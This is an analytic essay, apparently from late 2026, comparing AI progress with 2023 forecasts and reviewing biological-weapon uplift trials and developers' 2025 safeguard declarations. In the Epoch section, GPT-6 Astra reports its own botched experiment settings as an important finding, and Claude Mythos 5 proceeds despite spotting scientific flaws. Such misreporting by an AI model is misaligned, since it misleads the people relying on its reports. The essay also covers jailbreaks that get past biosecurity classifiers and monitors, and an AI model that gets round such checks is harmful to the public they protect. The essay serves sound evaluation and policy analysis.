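On the 2024 AIME, a 15-question mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 1.8 questions on average. o1 solved 11.1 with one attempt per question, 12.5 when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 13.9 when another trained model picked the best of 1,000. Accuracy rose smoothly with both training and thinking time when OpenAI plotted compute on a logarithmic scale, so equal gains still required multiplying the compute, much as they had in pretraining.

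In simulated programming contests, o1 did better than 89% of human competitors, compared with 11% for GPT-4o. It also outscored experts with doctorates on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Its gain over GPT-4o there was smallest in biology, the subject most relevant to Amodei's forecast. OpenAI reported an increase from 59.5% to 92.8% in physics, from 40.2% to 64.7% in chemistry, and from 61.6% to 69.2% in biology. GPQA Diamond has only about twenty biology questions, so the biology result is rough.

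OpenAI announced the next model, o3, on 20 December 2024, a week after Sutskever's talk. Until then, the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems whose answers a program can check, had been 2%. According to Epoch AI, the best score after o3 was 24%.

### What the sceptics got right

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scores in the table come from Epoch AI, except the last, which comes from *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Barry and Lee, 2026).

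| Model | Date | Reasoning model | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 125.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | No | 130.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 142.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | No | 137.2 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Yes | 146.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Yes | 154.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Yes | 166 |

Anyone who looked at the public record in early 2024 could reasonably have thought that the rapid progress of 2022 and 2023 was over. By March 2024, a year after GPT-4's release, the best score had risen by less than one point. GPT-4 led for about a year, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

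The reports about Orion hold up fairly well too. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and it scored five points below o1, which had come out two months earlier. Its 11-point gain over GPT-4 was smaller than GPT-4's 21-point gain over InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, but larger than GPT-4's seven-point gain over GPT-3.5, though the estimates for these early models are very uncertain. Still, those 11 points took two years, and GPT-5 scored 13 points above GPT-4.5 only six months later. GPT-5 also used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had put its effort into further training of a smaller model.

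The sceptics were right that making pretraining runs bigger was no longer enough, but any who concluded that AI progress as a whole was slowing were wrong. Epoch AI's dashboard shows the best score rising by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Pretraining also continued, and OpenAI credited it alongside reinforcement learning when it launched GPT-6 Astra.

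Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more carefully. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data on each of four measures and checked how well each curve predicted the later data. Progress had clearly sped up on three of the measures, including the length of task that AI agents can complete. On those three, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions overall, and the reasoning line was two to three times as steep.

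The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The researchers had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so they could easily have missed a change. They also noted that the three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically. Progress may have been slower in other areas.

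Reasoning models may not have caused all of the acceleration. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that the index's growth had risen from about 8 points a year to about 15, but dated the change to April 2024, five months before o1. Several things changed around the same time, including how much reinforcement learning developers used and how much computation they spent on each answer.

Amodei's general forecast therefore did well on speed, but his description of progress as "predictable" was less accurate. His third factor, better algorithms, was broad enough to cover reasoning models, but a senator could not have predicted from his figures that the leading method would change within 14 months. The change also made the size of a pretraining run a worse guide to what a model could do, which is a problem for laws that use compute thresholds.

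### Forecasts against results, 2025 and 2026

Progress stayed fast through 2025 and 2026. The best FrontierMath score went from 24% after o3 to about 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out how to act in unfamiliar environments. ARC-AGI-3's creators said the model used its moves more efficiently than their human baseline on 96% of the levels.

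These results surprised most people who had made predictions. The writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, though Todd thought their errors were small. When they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18.

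Todd was more bullish than most, but his forecasts were also too low. In August 2025 he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which models passed within months. He explained that in early 2025 he hadn't known whether the faster trend would last, so he had often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one.

Forecasters underestimated AI progress most in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of those, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Former Google chief executive Eric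 Schmidt predicted the advance in July 2025, and Marcus called his forecast pure fantasy.

Revenue also grew faster than forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

However, Todd's title is a little too strong. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for 2025 alone was almost exactly right on FrontierMath (40% against 40.7%) and fairly close on most other tests. The clear exception was a hacking benchmark, where forecasters were 20 points too low. A one-year forecast is easier than a longer one, and some respondents probably already knew about o3.

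Some people did expect faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, described AI automating its own research within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised this to about 75% in July 2026. Todd also found that most forecasters had been right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output yet. His scoring covers forecasts from 2025, not the warnings of 2023, but it shows that even after o1 and o3, most people expected slower progress than followed.

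### Work that is hard to mark

Benchmarks can exaggerate how useful a model is, because developers train on similar problems and test designers favour questions that a machine can mark. To avoid these problems, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested six leading models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the output against the same standards as employees' work.

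The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The requirements they missed may have been the harder ones, so they weren't necessarily 65% of the way to doing the job. Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes if an employee had submitted it. When GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models, it allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1, asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style, produced a cluttered one despite having plenty of examples to copy.

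The models did better on clearly defined work. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others. None of the six, including the two that top the capabilities index, met the standard for employees.

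These failures count against the idea that AI in 2026 could replace skilled staff, but Amodei's 2023 forecast did not require that. He worried that people would use AI to fill gaps in their own knowledge, and a person can correct a model's mistakes along the way. The mistakes offer less protection when that person knows enough to notice them. An Epoch AI researcher can see that an experiment failed because of its settings, but a novice following a model's instructions in a laboratory might not recognize a similar error.

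## Whether AI came to help with biological weapons: the experiments

The most specific warning of 2023 was Amodei's forecast that between July 2025 and July 2026, AI might fill in all the missing steps towards a large-scale biological attack. Researchers can test for this by giving two groups the same task, one with an AI model and the other with only the internet. They use the term "uplift" for how much better people do with an AI model than with ordinary resources such as web search.

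Researchers cannot run these experiments with real weapons, so they use substitutes. They ask questions about laboratory problems, have specialists grade written attack plans, or watch people attempt harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills. A real attacker would need knowledge, a workable plan and practical skill, so a model that supplied only one of these would not be enough.

### The first trials, with the models of 2023

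The earliest of these trials used chatbots from the summer of 2023, when Amodei testified. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, asked 12 teams of three researchers to play attackers, such as a doomsday cult or a terrorist group, and write a plan within seven weeks. RAND, the US research organisation behind the trial, gave each of four scenarios to three teams. One of the three had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two chatbots, which RAND did not name. Eight specialists in biology and security then scored how workable the plans were, from 1 (hopeless) to 9 (flawless).

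Plans written with a chatbot averaged 3.30, slightly below the 3.52 average for plans written with only the internet. If the chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time (p = 0.64). None of the plans scored high enough to count as satisfactory, and RAND concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond what these models could help with.

With only 12 teams, though, the trial could detect only a large effect. Its statistics imply a margin of error of about one point in either direction, so RAND would probably have missed a half-point gain from using a chatbot. The choice of team members seems to have mattered more than AI did. An extra team of people skilled at getting around chatbots' refusals got the highest score, 5.24. However, fewer specialists marked its plan, and they skipped a discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores. After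 reading the chat logs, Mouton and colleagues attributed most of that team's success in biology to diligent reading of scientific papers.

Refusals may also have hidden an effect. One of the two chatbots refused to answer many detailed questions, and its users went back to Google. RAND therefore measured the help the chatbots gave, which may be less than the underlying models could have given. That makes the result a poor guide to open-weight models, because users can retrain those to stop refusing.

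OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), published the same month, describes a larger trial. It tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half only the internet. Everyone worked alone for up to five hours on five research tasks covering the stages of creating a biological threat. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points out of 10 higher for accuracy than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it, but neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI acknowledged that with 100 people it could have detected only very large effects.

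Only the experts used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, so the trial cannot show whether their larger gain came from their own training, the unrestricted model or chance.

The finding of "no significant uplift" also depended on a choice of method. Walsh (2024) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that OpenAI had applied a statistical correction that raised the threshold for significance, and that the results would have been significant without it. Critics disputed whether the correction was appropriate. Walsh also pointed out that participants who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, so someone who knew almost everything could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. This scoring is harsh, but a real attempt might also fail because of a missed early step.

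Both trials fit Amodei's claim that the 2023 models gave incomplete and unreliable help. They provide little evidence about his forecast, which concerned later models.

### Models overtake specialists on written questions

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio designed the Virology Capabilities Test around practical problems in laboratory work with viruses. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it picks out all the true ones and no others. Random guessing would succeed about 6% of the time with four statements and 0.1% with ten. Virologists answering questions in their own specialties got about 22% right. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI and colleagues.

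In early 2025, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 outscored 94% of virologists in their own specialties, according to METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. Anthropic reported that its Claude models went from below expert level to comfortably above it within a year. Claude Mythos 5 scored 56% in June 2026.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published in December, reports a score of about 61% for OpenAI's newest model. The model scored about the same on a revised version of the test that makes it harder to find answers by shortcuts, so it probably wasn't just exploiting clues in the wording. It did slightly better than earlier models on a test about human pathogens, but worse on one of molecular biology and one of highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio found no distinct step change in its biological capabilities.

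The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes when presenting another model's results. It measures knowledge relevant to the risk, not the ability to carry out an attack. The virologists also worked without the colleagues they would normally consult. Even so, o3's result undermined one reason to doubt Amodei's forecast, namely that models could only repeat what anyone can find in textbooks.

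A model that knows the answer may still be of little use to a beginner who doesn't know what to ask. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether beginners could benefit. The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Some had only the internet, and others also had models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The eight sets of tasks were all done on a computer, and the longest allowed up to 13 hours.

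With AI, beginners' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times as many correct answers. Their odds of answering correctly were 4.16 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), a larger figure because it compares odds rather than success rates. On the Virology Capabilities Test, their score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, above the experts' 22.2%. They beat the experts on three of the four question sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores, and did worse than the experts on molecular biology.

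The models often scored higher alone than beginners did using them. On the molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49% alone, while beginners using AI scored 25%. Some beginners may have asked poor questions or rejected good answers. Safeguards did little to hold them back, since about 90% of those with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them.

The evidence for a large benefit is good, but it comes from a small group. Ten people answered all the written questions, each working sometimes with AI and sometimes without it. The other 47 did the programming tasks. Participants also knew whether they had AI, which may have affected their effort or confidence.

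### Beginners in the laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran the largest trial so far of whether this knowledge helps people do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the 153 participants, who were mostly undergraduates and had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five harmless tasks that resemble parts of the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a goal for each task and a full set of equipment, but no instructions.

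Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, had access to both AI and the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The AI group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

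Fewer people finished than the organisers had expected, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a survey before the results came out, specialists and superforecasters predicted that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. They overestimated how much AI would help beginners, although forecasters had underestimated its progress in mathematics.

The AI group did better on some other measures. In one core task, growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (p = 0.059), and those with AI finished about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger and statistically significant. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step.

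In an analysis they designed after seeing the data, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). The benefit was most likely modest, and mid-2025 models are unlikely to give people like the participants a very large benefit on the average task.

An earlier pilot also suggested a benefit but was far too small to establish one. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave a routine three-day task to ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Three of the five with OpenAI's o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. One more success in the internet-only group would have halved the gap, and staff helped anyone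 who got stuck.

### Why paper and bench disagree

Zhang and colleagues found a large benefit, while Active Site found at most a small one. Both trials used o3, Gemini 2.5 models and Claude Opus 4, so the difference in results can't be due to the choice of models.

Part of the answer is that going from 5% to 17%, though a big improvement, still means getting more than four out of five questions wrong. A written test gives a beginner credit for each correct answer, but in a laboratory one mistake can ruin everything that depends on it. Help that is often wrong may therefore let someone make more progress without finishing. The higher rates on intermediate steps fit this explanation.

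Another explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by doing something and struggle to put into words. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to copy from a video than from text. But growing cells was supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, and more than half of the beginners managed it without AI.

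Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier to building weapons. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build an explosive. The case shows that some people get past this barrier, but not how many it stops, because those who fail rarely become known.

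Bad advice from the models was a large part of the problem. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), by researchers from SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the Active Site participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. It concentrated on a task that begins with choices people can make entirely on a computer, where a good model ought to be most useful.

The models had done this part less well than it appeared from the original records. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 had requested materials for the task, and 56 of those appeared to have asked for the right ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, so most seemed to have failed at the bench. But many had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, only 29 people were following a plan that could have worked.

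Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the rate of 12 out of 56. If all 60 had followed a workable plan and succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose a workable plan may also have been better at the practical work. Still, many of the failures that had looked like clumsiness came from a faulty plan.

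Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled these participants, and that they respond better to badly worded questions. This is good evidence that a new trial would find more uplift, but it doesn't show how much more. Better advice would prevent some failures, but participants who got further would then face difficulties that those in the first trial rarely reached.

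Some participants also used the models poorly. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph could have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. People who used AI more did not succeed more often at growing cells, so more practice with prompts might not have helped, especially for beginners who could not tell good advice from bad.

### Trained biologists and the models of 2026

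People with more training should be better at catching such mistakes, and developers have tested this through written exercises. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its report on the model's abilities and risks, describes one such trial. Biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons or biodefence, had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory plan for a difficult virology task. The model ran without its safeguards. Graders looked for 18 possible errors, each enough to make the whole plan fail.

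The 12 biologists who used Claude Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, and 10 who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, made 6.6. Six who had only the internet did significantly worse than the Mythos group. Nobody produced a complete plan, and the best plan still contained two fatal errors. Anthropic had decided to treat an average below 1.8 as a notable capability.

These groups are small, so a difference of about one error may not mean much. In a previous trial, biologists using the older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than those using its successor, although they could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 errors when it worked without a biologist, so the human experts seem to have added little. Anthropic stressed that there would be a significant gap between writing even a perfect plan and carrying it out.

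More than a dozen specialists also questioned the model directly. Their median rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Several said it helped most where the user knew least. One warned that people might get this impression because they don't notice errors outside their own field.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, contains stronger evidence that AI can replace specialist knowledge. Anthropic paired six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, with experts in using language models and asked each pair to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three pairs without a specialist produced better plans than all three pairs with one. The pairs had 16 hours to do work that graders estimated would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI. However, six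 pairs is a very small sample, and no pair worked without AI, so the time saved is only an estimate.

Results were weaker for the five teams that planned an attack, each of which combined a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled AI user. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but experts found critical gaps in every plan. The reviewers also found that the model favored complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work, and that it often identified a scientific flaw in a request but went ahead anyway.

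Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, since Anthropic designed the tests and published only summaries. Independent groups often lack access to unreleased models or to versions without safeguards, as Walsh observed about the 2024 trials. The judgement of human experts has also become more important as models pass the automated tests. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that Anthropic relied mostly on exercises involving expert judgement when it decided that a later model could not replace the rare expertise needed for a *new* kind of weapon. Amodei's forecast, however, did not depend on new kinds of weapon.

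All of these trials with trained biologists covered only written work. No public trial seems to have tested whether AI helps them in the laboratory. This is a serious gap because trained biologists already have the hands-on skills that beginners lack and are better placed to reject bad advice. They may therefore gain a dangerous ability from AI sooner than beginners do, even though they are far fewer and need less help to begin with.

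Such a trial would be hard to run. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site study, explained in an essay for METR that expert teams are harder to recruit than beginners and that success in original research is harder to define. The trial with beginners cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. He proposed running large trials about twice a year, with quicker tests in between.

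### What had arrived by July 2026

Amodei's forecast about knowledge largely came true, slightly early. By the spring of 2025, before the period he had predicted, a model was outscoring most specialists on practical questions, and beginners could use models of that generation to beat experts on some tests. "All the missing steps" is still too strong, because even Claude Mythos 5 got 44% of the virology questions wrong. But an attacker without AI would have had to find a cooperative specialist, and the specialists did much worse.

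The forecast about planning had not come true by July 2026. Models improved plans and saved a great deal of time, but every plan in Anthropic's trials still had a serious flaw. The trials may understate the danger somewhat, because participants had 16 hours and could not test anything, while a real group could spend months correcting its mistakes. But the group would first have to work out which step had failed, and this would be harder because models present guesses and established facts with equal confidence.

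Whether AI helps with the practical work remains unproven. Active Site's result is evidence against the idea that the models available at the start of the window could help most beginners complete that work. It is much weaker evidence about the models available at its end a year later, which gave better advice. Active Site removed the filters, but many participants could not get the best help the models could give, so the result may understate what even the earlier models could do.

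Amodei forecast only a substantial risk, so these gaps do not show that he overstated the danger. The trials do not show that he estimated it correctly either. Because they could not rule the danger out, Anthropic and OpenAI had already tightened their biological safeguards before the trials produced even this limited evidence.

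## What developers declared when they raised biological safeguards in 2025

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than it had used for any earlier model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind took similar steps over the next ten weeks. The companies declared only that they could no longer rule out that AI could help people make biological weapons, not that they had found it could.

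### Anthropic's rule and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety rules first published in September 2023, sorts protections into AI Safety Levels. Every model before Claude Opus 4 ran under level 2 (ASL-2), which includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Level 3 (ASL-3) requires stricter protections and applies when Anthropic cannot rule out that a model has a dangerous capability. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines that capability as giving significant help to people with basic technical training who want to acquire, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An undergraduate science degree would count as such training.

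Anthropic's policy requires the stricter protections if a model reaches the threshold, or if the company has not yet established that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic had established this for its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 crossed the threshold. It said it might remove the protections from Claude Opus 4 if further testing was reassuring.

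Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 raised doubts because it did better on tasks about acquiring viruses, behaved more worryingly when experts probed it, and struck several outside testers as qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released alongside it, had improved less and stayed under ASL-2, so the rule did not automatically put every new model under stricter safeguards.

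However, after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet and before it had these results, Anthropic decided to put its next most advanced model under ASL-3 protections even if it had not found that the model needed them. It wanted the protections working before they became necessary, and it expected to learn from running them. The date of the declaration therefore reflects the company's planning and release schedule as well as what the model could do.

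Some of the new protections limit what users can get from the model. Anthropic added classifiers, which are separate language models that read users' requests and Claude's answers in real time and block a narrow range of content, at first only content about biological weapons. They were mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which work reliably across many questions. According to experts Anthropic consulted, an attacker would need help many times over a long period, so a single leaked fact matters much less. Anthropic also offered outsiders rewards for finding universal jailbreaks, and it could exempt vetted organisations from some of the blocking.

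Other protections guard the model's weights (its trained parameters), because a thief who had them could run the model without any classifiers. Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to authorise access. It also limited how fast data can leave its systems, which gives staff more time to notice if someone is copying the weights. Anthropic designed these controls mainly against criminals and other non-state attackers.

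### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

On 17 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web, run code and work through long tasks. It was the first product OpenAI treated as "High" in biology. OpenAI defined that level, according to BGR, as meaningful assistance to "novice actors with basic relevant training", enough to let them create biological or chemical threats. It had previously rated its o3 model below that level.

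OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the agent met the definition. OpenAI's earlier models had already been close, and the company reasoned that several small improvements could together be enough for a model to meet it, even if none looked important by itself.

The test results were mixed. The agent correctly answered four of ten very hard questions from SecureBio that depended mostly on searching the scientific literature, while o3 averaged 1.5. On the hardest questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, the agent did no better than o3. Seven specialists who each spent three to five hours with an unrestricted version thought it could help users a great deal, especially graduate students with laboratory experience. They also found mistakes that could set back a semi-experienced person by months.

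OpenAI also asked people with scientific training outside biology to take two one-hour quizzes about known biological agents, one with the AI agent and one with only ordinary resources such as search engines. On one topic, those with the AI agent averaged 50.5% and those without it 44.7%. On the other, the averages were 36.9% and 37.8%. OpenAI designed the trial to detect only a large effect. Because participants used a version of the public product, which was meant to withhold dangerous help, the quizzes are better evidence about the safeguards than about the underlying model.

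Those safeguards included a fast monitor that picks out conversations about biology and a slower reasoning model that then checks whether the content would give dangerous help. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the slower monitor caught 84% of the dangerous content, but 35% of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI also bans users who seek help with weapons and may report extreme cases to the police.

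Google DeepMind made its announcement on 1 August, with the reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The company sets a critical level for each danger and an earlier warning level that prompts a closer look. According to its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the model had enough knowledge of some stages of some scenarios to reach the warning level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company needed more study to decide whether the model had also reached the critical level. In the meantime, it added filters, monitoring and account suspensions. It also noted that a real attempt would require restricted materials and specialised skills as well.

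| Model | Date | Capability the company was worried about | What it declared | Relation to Amodei's window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 22 May 2025 | Significant help with a weapon for people with basic technical training | Could not rule it out | Two months before it opened |
| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | 17 July 2025 | Meaningful help for a novice in creating severe biological harm | No definitive evidence, but treated as "High" | Eight days before it opened |
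| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | 1 August 2025 | Significant help for a poorly resourced attacker, substantially raising the ability to cause mass casualties | Warning level reached; critical level undecided | One week after it opened |

### From "cannot rule out" to "can"

ASL-3 came 22 months after Amodei's testimony, but this does not show that his forecast came true two months early. He had warned that AI might fill in *all* the missing steps towards a large-scale attack. A model could cross Anthropic's threshold by giving significant help, yet still leave an attacker stuck at one of those steps. In addition, none of the three companies said that its model had crossed the relevant threshold.

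How much weaker their claim is depends on how confident a company wants to be before it uses only ordinary protections. Suppose it requires at least 95% confidence that a model is below the threshold. An elevated safeguard level then shows only that the company put the chance that the model had reached the threshold above 5%, which could mean 10% or 90%. None of the three published such a figure. A company can also lose confidence because its tests have become too easy or it has run out of time before a release. Anthropic said that determining a model's status takes longer as models approach a threshold.

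Google DeepMind later reported in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) that further analysis had confirmed that Deep Think was below the critical level. This doesn't make the August precautions a mistake, since the rule is meant to produce some false alarms. But it does show that when a developer says it cannot rule out a capability, it is unsafe to assume that the model has it.

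By then Google DeepMind had also changed its definition to depend more on how much additional harm a model would be expected to cause in the real world, and less on its capabilities alone. Under the new definition, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the warning level, although it outscored Deep Think on the biology tests where the two differed significantly. The change is defensible, because the trials with beginners had shown that good answers do not translate directly into success in the lab. But nobody can now use the company's ratings to trace how the danger grew from one model to the next.

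OpenAI kept its "High" rating in biology, applying it to GPT-5's reasoning model and later to the versions of GPT-5.6 it released in August 2026. The rating was a precaution, so its continued use does not confirm that the models were dangerous.

People often left out the uncertainty when they described these decisions. Fortune (2025) wrote that OpenAI's rating "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, gave TIME a more alarming account than his company's report did. He said that someone could try to synthesise something like COVID, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

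The declarations are still evidence of progress. Anthropic could rule out the danger for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but not for its successor, as we would expect if models were gradually filling in the missing steps. Amodei's forecast would look much worse if every leading developer had still been confident in July 2026 that its models were far below these thresholds.

### Reasons to exaggerate

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive, Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision about a model's safety level. Amodei thus helped decide whether his own company's model might pose the kind of danger he had predicted. A separate internal team criticised the evidence first, and Anthropic consulted outside experts, but the company made the decision itself.

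Anthropic's safeguards suggest that it was sincere about the danger, but not that it thought the danger probable. Its warning could have been marketing, since saying that a product may be dangerously capable also advertises its capability, and a reputation for caution may win over customers and legislators. But Anthropic also paid for extra computation and accepted that its classifiers would sometimes block legitimate work, which a company that only wanted publicity could have avoided. These burdens were probably small, since Anthropic called the additional computing cost moderate and expected false alarms to affect only a narrow range of traffic.

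The decisions by OpenAI and Google DeepMind help to answer the charge of self-interest, since neither had much reason to vindicate the forecast of Anthropic, a competitor. But the three companies' findings were not independent. SecureBio advised Anthropic on how an attack might unfold, tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI and wrote some of the questions that Google DeepMind used. If SecureBio's tests overstate how much a model's knowledge would help an attacker, all three companies could have made the same mistake.

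The UK government's AI Security Institute found seven universal jailbreaks that worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI fixed them before release. This is good evidence that outside scrutiny improved the safeguards, but the institute was not judging whether the underlying model could help a novice build a weapon. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, praised OpenAI's caution in acting without definitive evidence, but that praise is not evidence that the danger had arrived.

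A model released without safety information could still be unsafe. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* contrasted OpenAI's decision with xAI's release of Grok 4 the week before, which came without any safety information. Testers then found that Grok 4 would give detailed instructions for making two nerve agents. An adviser to xAI said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but it had not published the results.

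Anthropic was also criticized over its 2023 commitment to define ASL-4, the next level up, by the time it reached ASL-3. In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the journalist Lovely (2025) pointed out that the company released Claude Opus 4 before fully defining ASL-4. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the old policy, and that the current policy did define the capabilities that would require ASL-4. Lovely answered that the current policy still lacked the detailed warning tests Anthropic had promised in 2023. A reader added that Anthropic had weakened its security requirements about a week before the release.

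Lovely's argument was stronger, because the original promise covered the tests as well as the thresholds. His point gives outsiders reason to rely less on a declaration when the company that makes it also writes the rules, judges whether it has followed them and can change them before a release. It isn't evidence about whether Claude Opus 4 was dangerous.

### What scientists used Claude for in 2026

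All this evidence came from tests. Anthropic published its first account of worrying biological research by actual users on 10 September 2026, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The report describes five cases, all involving users in countries where the company does not offer its service. CBS News covered it in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026), under a headline about "possible biological weapons development".

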